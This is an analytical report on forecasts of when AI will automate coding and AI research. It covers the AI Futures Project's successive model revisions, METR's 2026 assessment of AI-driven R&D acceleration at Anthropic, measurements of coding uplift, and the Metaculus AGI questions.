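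Kwa's summary of the equations, in the same LessWrong discussion, traces how coding help turns into progress. As in GATE, the work that AI cannot do yet limits the total. Extra coders working in parallel also get in each other's way, so research speeds up only with about the square root of coding labour. A hundred times as much labour makes coding ten times as fast. Faster coding helps only so far as there is enough compute for experiments. The last steps are

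> research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

> yearly growth of software efficiency ∝ research effort ÷ S^β

where S is the software efficiency already reached and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a β of 0.5, software that is 100 times as efficient as today's needs ten times the research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

With Lifland's median settings, software research in late 2025 was only 1.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The future speedup is very uncertain. The forecasters' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2x to about 200x.

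After the automated coder arrives, the forecast no longer uses the time horizon. Most of the acceleration then comes from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, as AI takes over that choice from the researchers it surpasses. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so further progress also depends on more compute.

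### A requirement without time horizons

Kwa's simpler model has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. He estimates that AI could automate 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026, and assumes that this share follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The share never reaches 100% in his model, so he forecasts when it will reach 99%, with a median of 2032.

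Kwa's assumptions also imply that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. With the middle of his ranges, going from the January 2026 level to 99% automation takes 6.3 orders of magnitude more, or 5.7 years of growth at 13x a year. The extremes give 3.0 and 10.4 orders of magnitude. Kwa expected direct measures of AI's usefulness to constrain the forecast much better than time horizons do, but his own inputs were educated guesses and leave the requirement about as uncertain as before. His model is more stable mainly because it excludes the possibility that doublings get much easier.

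### The longer forecasts of 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates for AGI later while they were building the new model. The AI Futures Project lists their medians:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

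Lifland changed his forecast in July after corrections to the April model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November he was reacting to early results from the new model. Kokotajlo recorded his August median after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, and by November he thought events were running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

These revisions are small compared with others the two men have made. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, judging by the probabilities he gave at the time. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in mid-2024. He no longer remembers exactly why he made the last part of that change, but thinks it was partly because he spent time with people who expected AGI soon.

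The project can account for the change in its model more precisely than for the changes in its authors' minds. With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new model puts it in December 2031. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI research before the milestone | 2 years |
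| New parameter estimates, mostly for how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments counted as an input to software research | 1 year |

(The old method gave September 2028 when horizons grew exponentially, which would make the delay 3.25 years.)

Only the new parameter estimates have much effect on the compute requirement. The other four years come from slower growth towards that requirement. The change in the first row occurred because the April model ignored the growing difficulty of software research and overestimated how useful AI would be halfway to the milestone. A programming error caused half of that overestimate.

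New measurements made even less difference. The project attributes 0.6 years of the delay to 80% horizons growing more slowly than it expected. It did not use Claude Opus 4.5's strong 50% horizon, because its model uses only 80% horizons. So about an eighth of the five-year delay came directly from evidence about AI systems, and most of the rest came from correcting how the model treated research.

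After adjusting the model's output, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. He added less time for unknown mistakes than he had in April, because he thought the new model had been better tested.

The model's output conflicted with Kokotajlo's sense that an automated coder could not be more than five years away. He mostly deferred to the model, then added a year out of caution, which gave him 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the superhuman AI researcher. He also widened the range, leaving a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

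### The headlines of January 2026

News outlets reported these changes as a retreat from a 2027 prediction. The Irish Examiner wrote in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie wrote that he and his colleagues now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s, instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

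Neither Kokotajlo's nor Lifland's median for AGI was 2027 when they published *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the team began writing, but he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team still regarded 2027 as at or near the most likely single year. The papers were comparing this most likely year with the result of running the new model at Lifland's median inputs.

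Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2030 to mid-2032. Their forecasts slipped somewhat more than these dates show, because the milestone had also become easier. Even so, the slip was about half of what a reader would infer from "2027" and "the early 2030s".

With Lifland's settings, the output of the time-horizon method moved from early 2027 to the end of 2031. It would have been about right to report this as a five-year change in the model. The headline comparison mistakenly presented it as a five-year change in what Kokotajlo believed, and implied that he had been confident about 2027. The project has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default on its website and added a paragraph on uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

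### The reversal of April 2026

Three months later both forecasters moved their dates earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder goes from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The starting dates are slightly earlier than those in the December announcement.) Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The update gives four reasons:

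- The project switched to METR's revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1.
- It added results for newly tested models, namely Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the present doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

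The new tasks and new models affect the date mainly by changing the doubling time, so the list contains two distinct changes to the inputs. To see the size of each change's effect, suppose the best AI system in April 2026 has an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, and a working year is 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon is 6,000 hours, which is 4,000 times the present horizon, so reaching it takes 12.0 doublings. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 10.4 doublings.

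| Settings | Doublings | Doubling time | Wait, equal doublings | Wait, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December settings | 12.0 | 5.5 months | 66 months | 39 months |
| Shorter doubling time only | 12.0 | 4 months | 48 months | 29 months |
| Lower required horizon only | 10.4 | 5.5 months | 57 months | 37 months |
| April settings | 10.4 | 4 months | 42 months | 27 months |

If each doubling takes the same time, the old settings give October 2031 and the new ones give about October 2029. The shorter doubling time alone moves the date 18 months earlier, and the lower horizon alone moves it nine months earlier.

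Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 is about 27 months after April 2026, so it is earlier than either of those dates. The simple calculation leaves out that, in his settings, each doubling is easier than the last, and that AI increasingly speeds up the research. Both bring his date forward, while slower growth in compute and staff delays it. The last column matches his new median almost exactly, but this is partly luck, because the 10% is only illustrative and the column omits both AI's help and the slower growth in inputs.

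Lifland forecasts a later date from much the same evidence. The update mentions no change to his 125-year requirement. If he kept it, he needs 17.3 doublings, which would take about 78 months at 4.5 months each. If each doubling were 10% shorter than the one before, they would take 38 months and end in mid-2029. His median is a year later than that, which fits his habit of adding time for mistakes he has not found.

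April's revision lowered the compute requirement, whereas December's delay had come mostly from slower growth towards it. If effective compute grows 13x a year, each doubling of task length takes 0.51 orders of magnitude of effective compute when doublings happen every 5.5 months, and 0.37 when they happen every four months. If all doublings take equally long, Kokotajlo's changes reduce the remaining distance in the example from 6.1 orders of magnitude to 3.9.

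The April revision also rests more on evidence, though some of that evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR's faster trend came partly from changing its tasks. The results for the new models were informative because they continued the fast pace that had begun in 2024, whereas Kokotajlo had thought in December that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He had also said that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next revision to go that way. A forecaster who can predict the direction of his next revision should normally have made some of it already, so his December median may have been too late even given what he knew at the time.

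The update also mentions weaker evidence. Researchers at AI companies, some of whom the forecasters respect, were still predicting automated research sooner than the project did. Events had been moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario put a superhuman coder 23 months after its publication, which at 65% of that speed would take 35 months, until March 2028.

After the reversal, both men's dates for automated coding were roughly the same as in April 2025, about 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland, though they now referred to the easier milestone. Subtracting a year and a half from their January medians for AGI gives about mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland, still one to two years later than they had expected when they published *AI 2027*.

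## Coding uplift and revenue as anchors in late 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two "huge weaknesses" of that anchor: nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, and the forecast date depends heavily on whether doublings get easier. Both weaknesses had troubled readers of the December model.

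The project therefore added two other ways to set the compute requirement. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The other extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue. Each forecaster weights the three anchors, and the model combines the results. All three forecasters give coding uplift the most weight.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

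An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The simplest version of the method tracks the part above 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially:

> months to the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo put present coding uplift at 2x, the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20x, and the doubling time at 5 months. The uplift in excess of 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

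His three inputs rest on different kinds of evidence:

- For present uplift, he treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. It is the low end of a METR trial result that runs up to 1.2x. He also considered an Anthropic staff survey of April 2026, which averaged 4x, and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7x for all AI research labour.
- For the uplift needed, the full model gives 32x in the median case. He chose a lower figure because the model does not allow for companies using AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people.
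- For the doubling time, the staff surveys point to something shorter than 5 months. He lengthened it partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed a slower trend.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of present uplift, keeping the requirement at 20x.

| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's trial, low end | 8.9 | 44 months, to April 2030 | 31 months, to March 2029 |
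| 1.2x | METR's trial, high end | 6.6 | 33 months, to May 2029 | 23 months, to July 2028 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 months, to May 2028 | 15 months, to November 2027 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.7 | 13 months, to September 2027 | 9 months, to May 2027 |

The method largely solves the problem of choosing the endpoint. Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months, whereas forecasters using time horizons had disagreed about the endpoint by a factor of more than 100. But the date now depends heavily on the estimate of present uplift. Assuming 1.2x instead of 2x makes the date a year later, even though an engineer might struggle to notice the difference in a week's work.

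In the full model, present uplift and its doubling time determine how the share of automated coding tasks rises with effective compute. That curve determines how much compute the automated coder requires. Uplift grows roughly exponentially for most of the way, then faster near the end as the last tasks that need people are automated. Lifland and colleagues expect this final acceleration to matter much less than the shape of the time-horizon curve did.

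### Extrapolating revenue

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale on which Epoch AI rates models by their benchmark scores. So far, the leading developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning just after building an automated coder, then use the fitted curve to find the ECI score at that revenue.

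In the model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, so the score converts directly into a compute requirement. In August 2026 the best score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year. If effective compute was growing 13x a year, the rate METR assumed in its simpler model, revenue had been growing almost in proportion to it.

If the leading developer earns $60 billion a year and would earn $1 trillion with an automated coder, its revenue has to grow about 17-fold. That corresponds to 18 ECI points, or 15 months at the present rate. If the right figure were $3 trillion, it would take 20 months. Nobody can check the $1 trillion guess, but a threefold error in it changes the forecast by only about five months.

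The past relation between revenue and model quality may not last, because a developer can raise its revenue without a better model by using more of its chips to serve customers or by changing its prices. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but Lifland and colleagues expected growth to slow and used median rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, reaching the $1 trillion in the example would take 19 months.

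The relation of a tenfold rise in revenue per 15 ECI points describes Anthropic's growth better than the industry's. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, then at an annualised 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. At the combined 2025 rate, a tenfold rise would correspond to about 22 ECI points.

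### Measurements of coding uplift

Few researchers have measured uplift by experiment, and their results are far lower than engineers' own estimates. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84x. Afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, equivalent to an uplift of 1.25x.

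METR's later result of 1.04x to 1.2x, published in February 2026, suggests that newer tools had begun to help. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part in a study that could require them to work without it. The trials are also weak evidence about engineers inside AI companies, who may have better models and more practice with them.

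Anthropic's surveys have the opposite bias. According to Lifland and colleagues, the uplift its employees reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The part above 1x grew twelvefold, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The forecasters thought this exaggerated the trend because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the long-run trend in capability. They recalculated as if the model had come out when the trend would have reached its score, which stretches the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months.

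They recognised that employees probably overestimate uplift, but argued that the growth rate would still be informative unless the bias had grown too. This argument is weaker when uplift is close to 1, because a small error in the first figure can then greatly change the measured trend. The first survey reported 1.25x, the same speedup that developers in METR's 2025 trial believed they had when AI had actually slowed them down. If Anthropic's engineers were making the same mistake, their true uplift was 1 or less when the series began, and the amount above 1 has no doubling time.

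METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, concluding that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their own speed.

"Uplift" also refers to several different quantities. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a demanding version, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical employees had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes an uplift that large in this sense as very unlikely. An engineer who codes four times as fast but spends half of her old working time on other things finishes the same week's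 work only 1.6 times as fast. Greenblatt's 1.7x for all research labour could therefore be consistent with a 4x uplift on coding alone.

Output counts are also an unreliable measure of coding uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

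In a newer experiment, no one had to work without AI. Participants in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

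The pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure uplift over working without AI, but it is evidence about the trend. With Kokotajlo's inputs, uplift would have been 1.4x in February and 1.7x in June, a ratio of 1.2. The pilot's much larger ratio favours a shorter doubling time or a higher present uplift. However, AI does best on tasks like the pilot's, which had a clear score that the AI could check itself, so the gain on an engineer's whole job was probably smaller.

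### Agreement between the three anchors

With Kokotajlo's parameters, the three anchors gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. He said this struck him because he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied, and that it made him somewhat more confident. He adopted the model's date almost unchanged.

| Forecaster | Median in April 2026 | Median in August 2026 | 80% range in August |
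|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | none published | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The anchors are less independent than three separate forecasts would be, because the same people chose all the parameters. They admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

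The three anchors also rely on the same projections of chips, staff and automated research. Each anchor sets only the compute requirement, and the projections turn it into a date. If those projections are too fast, all three dates are too early. The revenue and uplift data overlap too, because companies earn money from AI that helps programmers. In April the AI Futures Project cited the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion.

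The new anchor hardly changed Kokotajlo's compute requirement. If effective compute grows 13x a year, his 21-month wait corresponds to 2.0 orders of magnitude. His April time-horizon settings gave 2.5 orders of magnitude if each doubling was 10% easier than the last. Developers would have covered about 0.4 of those by August, leaving about 2.1.

If doublings do not get easier, his April settings leave about 3.5 orders of magnitude in August, and an uplift of 1.2x leaves a similar 3.1. Forecasters who disagreed about the shape of the time-horizon curve can therefore have much the same disagreement about present uplift. A well-designed trial could settle the disagreement about uplift, whereas nobody can yet observe time horizons of several years.

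Lifland again set his date later than the model's, for the same reasons as in December. Halstead thought the model's probability of an early arrival was too high. He cut the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One of his reasons was that uplift might stall if AI became more skilled without becoming more honest or reliable, since engineers would still have to check its work.

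The August update also changed what the forecasts mean. The project's documentation had implied that its dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. Since August, all their dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Part of the difference from earlier dates may therefore come from the new definition, though the project does not say how much.

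### The pace of AI 2027

The project also checks its forecasts by comparing measured quantities with the values in the *AI 2027* scenario, and expresses the actual pace as a percentage of the predicted one. In August the figure was between 70% and 90%, depending on which quantities the project included and how it combined them. The earlier figure was about 65%.

If AI continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario reached this milestone around the end of 2026, a few months before the superhuman coder it describes for March 2027. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier because of this comparison.

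The overall percentage hides large differences. In the earlier grading, AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the predicted level and uplift was at only 17%. Revenue has since overtaken the prediction. Part of uplift's shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. But uplift is the most relevant item on the list for a forecast of automated coding, and averaging it with quantities such as revenue makes the scenario look closer to schedule than it was. The project also removed some old benchmark and compute predictions from the August grading, so the rise from 65% is not purely due to faster progress.

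The scenario was more accurate about early 2026, a period it titled "Coding Automation", than about the middle of the year. Contrary to its predictions, China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies did not have the expected protection against sophisticated hackers. Its largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey the project used.

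### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence in August came mostly from surveys, individual judgement and public benchmarks. On 5 November METR published the first outside assessment with extensive access to a leading company's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the development of further AI. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews and took no payment.

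METR concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models the company has not released. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

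One such choice is where to put the bend in the trend line. In Anthropic's April analysis of Mythos Preview, growth after the bend was 1.86 times the earlier rate with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times with it at Opus 4.6, one model later. With few points after the bend, a few strong recent models can make the new slope look steep, so the later results were important in showing that the faster growth had lasted.

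Including models from every developer lowers the estimated acceleration from 1.9x to 1.4x. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may understate what its models could do, which would make its recent improvement look larger than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, 1.9x is an overestimate.

METR thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps" around 80%, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers and did not yet make the main contributions alone, although there were signs that this would change.

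The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If this figure is taken at face value as coding uplift, Kokotajlo's inputs imply that the automated coder is four months away. METR got the figure from interviews and informal Slack polls, and considered such reports difficult to interpret.

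METR found no shortage of compute, data or new ideas that would clearly stop further progress within a year, but it was not confident in this finding because its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation on uncutnews.ch, lists other ways METR could be wrong. The acceleration could be smaller than METR thought if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if the benchmarks overstate progress because their tasks are easy to check. It could be larger if some growth rates were still rising, or if practical effects had outpaced benchmark scores.

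Outsiders can do little to choose between these possibilities. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it, but not what it was. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

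Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the danger that worried METR.

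### Anthropic's own threshold

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version of that report was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2x, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

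In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97x and 2x is far smaller than the uncertainty in either party's estimate, so the data could not show whether the company had crossed the threshold.

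### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027, unless someone substantially and deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In August, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher had been the end of 2028 in Kokotajlo's model and around 2030 for Lifland.

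They cite METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change. From its figures of a doubled pace and an AI share of about 80%, they estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74). They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive of their August models, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

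Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making an engineer work 1.7 times as fast. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress, as in the project's April 2025 model, that half has to go 2.4 times as fast for the total to reach 1.7x. Researchers would have to become more than 2.4 times as productive, because experiments also need compute.

The project then used several methods to turn the new pace into a date.

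| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste as a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software can keep improving itself without more chips | 2027 |
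| Keep only the full model's runs that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods are cautious in that they leave out any further acceleration from AI research, but the staff reports may be too optimistic. Nearly all the methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement has the same weakness as the agreement among the August anchors.

The filtered model is the most aggressive and the hardest to interpret. It uses the August parameters but keeps only simulations in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7x in November. These simulations come from a small and unusual part of the distribution. Requiring them to also match a 1.2x speed-up in May makes the forecast later, because AI's contribution must then have grown more slowly.

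When a model considers an observation very unlikely, the observation may be wrong. Suppose the model gives a speed-up of at least 1.7x a 4% chance, and METR would report about what it did in 80% of cases where the speed-up was that large and in 15% of cases where it was smaller. METR's assessment then raises the chance of the large speed-up to only 18%. If METR would report the same thing in just 2% of cases where the speed-up was smaller, the chance rises to over 60%. Treating 1.7x as known leaves out this calculation, and the redactions prevent readers from judging how reliable the estimate is. The forecasters had other reasons to expect faster progress, so their conclusion need not depend on the filter.

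In earlier revisions, it was usually clear whether the compute requirement or the growth towards it had changed. Here the evidence is that feedback arrived sooner than the model predicted. That could mean the requirement is lower, or that AI is more useful at the same level of effective compute. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and acknowledged that the modelling might contain mistakes.

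The forecast's condition about a deliberate slowdown matters more than it would have a year earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and the forecasters used their update to call for a pause. If companies or governments acted on such calls, the superhuman AI researcher could arrive after 2027 without disproving the forecast.

### Responses to METR and the new dates

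According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She also said some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Her compute report had put even transformative AI around 2050, so this is a much larger change than her 2022 revision. But "naively" is an important qualification, and she called for much more and better evidence.

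Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones, which quotes both him and Cotra, describes such short timelines as an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom expect them a few years later. The article mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married as an example of how small this circle is, so their alarm and Kokotajlo's are not three independent readings of the evidence.

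Other readers thought the forecasters should have been less surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. On this view, forecasters who made a large revision in November were mostly correcting for not having believed the companies. The criticism is partly fair, but Anthropic had an interest in how people saw its progress, and METR's access gave outsiders a new reason to trust the claim.

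Sceptics criticised the missing evidence and METR's ties to AI companies. One wrote that the assessment "is missing too much". METR depends on companies for access, and one co-author declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR told Mother Jones that it takes no money from AI companies and tries to be open about its terms of work. It has also tightened its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer would now have to withdraw.

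The most substantial challenge came from OpenAI later in November. OpenAI found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly on a measure similar to METR's main one. Yet its employees clearly valued AI's help, since many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Mother Jones considered OpenAI's data richer than what METR had been able to publish. Naam drew a similar conclusion from the slow growth of OpenAI's time horizon on real work at 80% success.

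OpenAI's and METR's results can both be correct, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have progressed at different speeds. OpenAI's result fits the lower figure of 1.4x that METR obtained with all developers' models, and it makes it more plausible that part of the doubling came from Anthropic's unusually slow earlier growth. It also shows that engineers can rely heavily on AI without a matching rise in the pace of progress, whereas an extrapolation from coding uplift has to assume such a rise.

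## The Metaculus community's dates for general AI

Readers can often trace a new date from the AI Futures Project to a new input, but most Metaculus forecasters give no reasons for their dates. As of 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median date was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for a more demanding "general" system. In July, the first date was almost a year later and the second almost two years later.

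### The tests behind each date

Metaculus user Anthony (2020) opened the easier, "weak" question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The "strong" question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed that August. Both questions require a single system to pass four tests. The weak tests below come from the original wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the strong ones from the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

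| Kind of test | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the computer |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average across exam questions from many fields |
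| Mathematics or programming | A score at the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

The system must not be a bundle of specialised programs. For the weak question, it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. A public demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers can settle the weak question. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The official date is the day the developers first described the system publicly, even if the judges accept it much later.

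Neither question requires AI that changes the economy. In a comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), David Mathers points out that the tests matter little in themselves, and that readers assume an AI that passes them would also have abilities that do matter. Metaculus has a separate question on transformative AI. In February 2026 its median was May 2040, seven years later than the strong question's median.

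### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

Each forecaster enters a probability distribution over dates. According to Metaculus's FAQ, the site keeps everyone's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the forecast at rank n a weight of

> w(n) ∝ e^√n

The community median is the median of the weighted average of these distributions. With 1,800 forecasters, the 60 or so who forecast most recently have about half the weight. A few dozen active people can therefore move the median substantially, while someone who last forecast in 2021 hardly affects it.

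In 2023 readers disagreed about how much to trust the result. One commenter on Leong's post thought Metaculus's forecasts about general AI were no better than chance. Another, Vasco Grilo, checked the site's record using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The community's forecasts a year before resolution scored 0.254 on AI questions and 0.145 on all questions, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. The AI score supports the first commenter's view, but it covers only 13 questions, which had yes-or-no answers instead of dates. Grilo also noted that Epoch AI had given Metaculus more weight than Cotra in its review of judgement-based forecasts.

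### A neighbouring question about compute

Both questions resolve on what an AI system can do, so neither gives an estimate of the compute required. Forecasters could move their dates later because they expect a higher compute requirement or slower spending, or just because they have reconsidered an awkward test in the resolution criteria.

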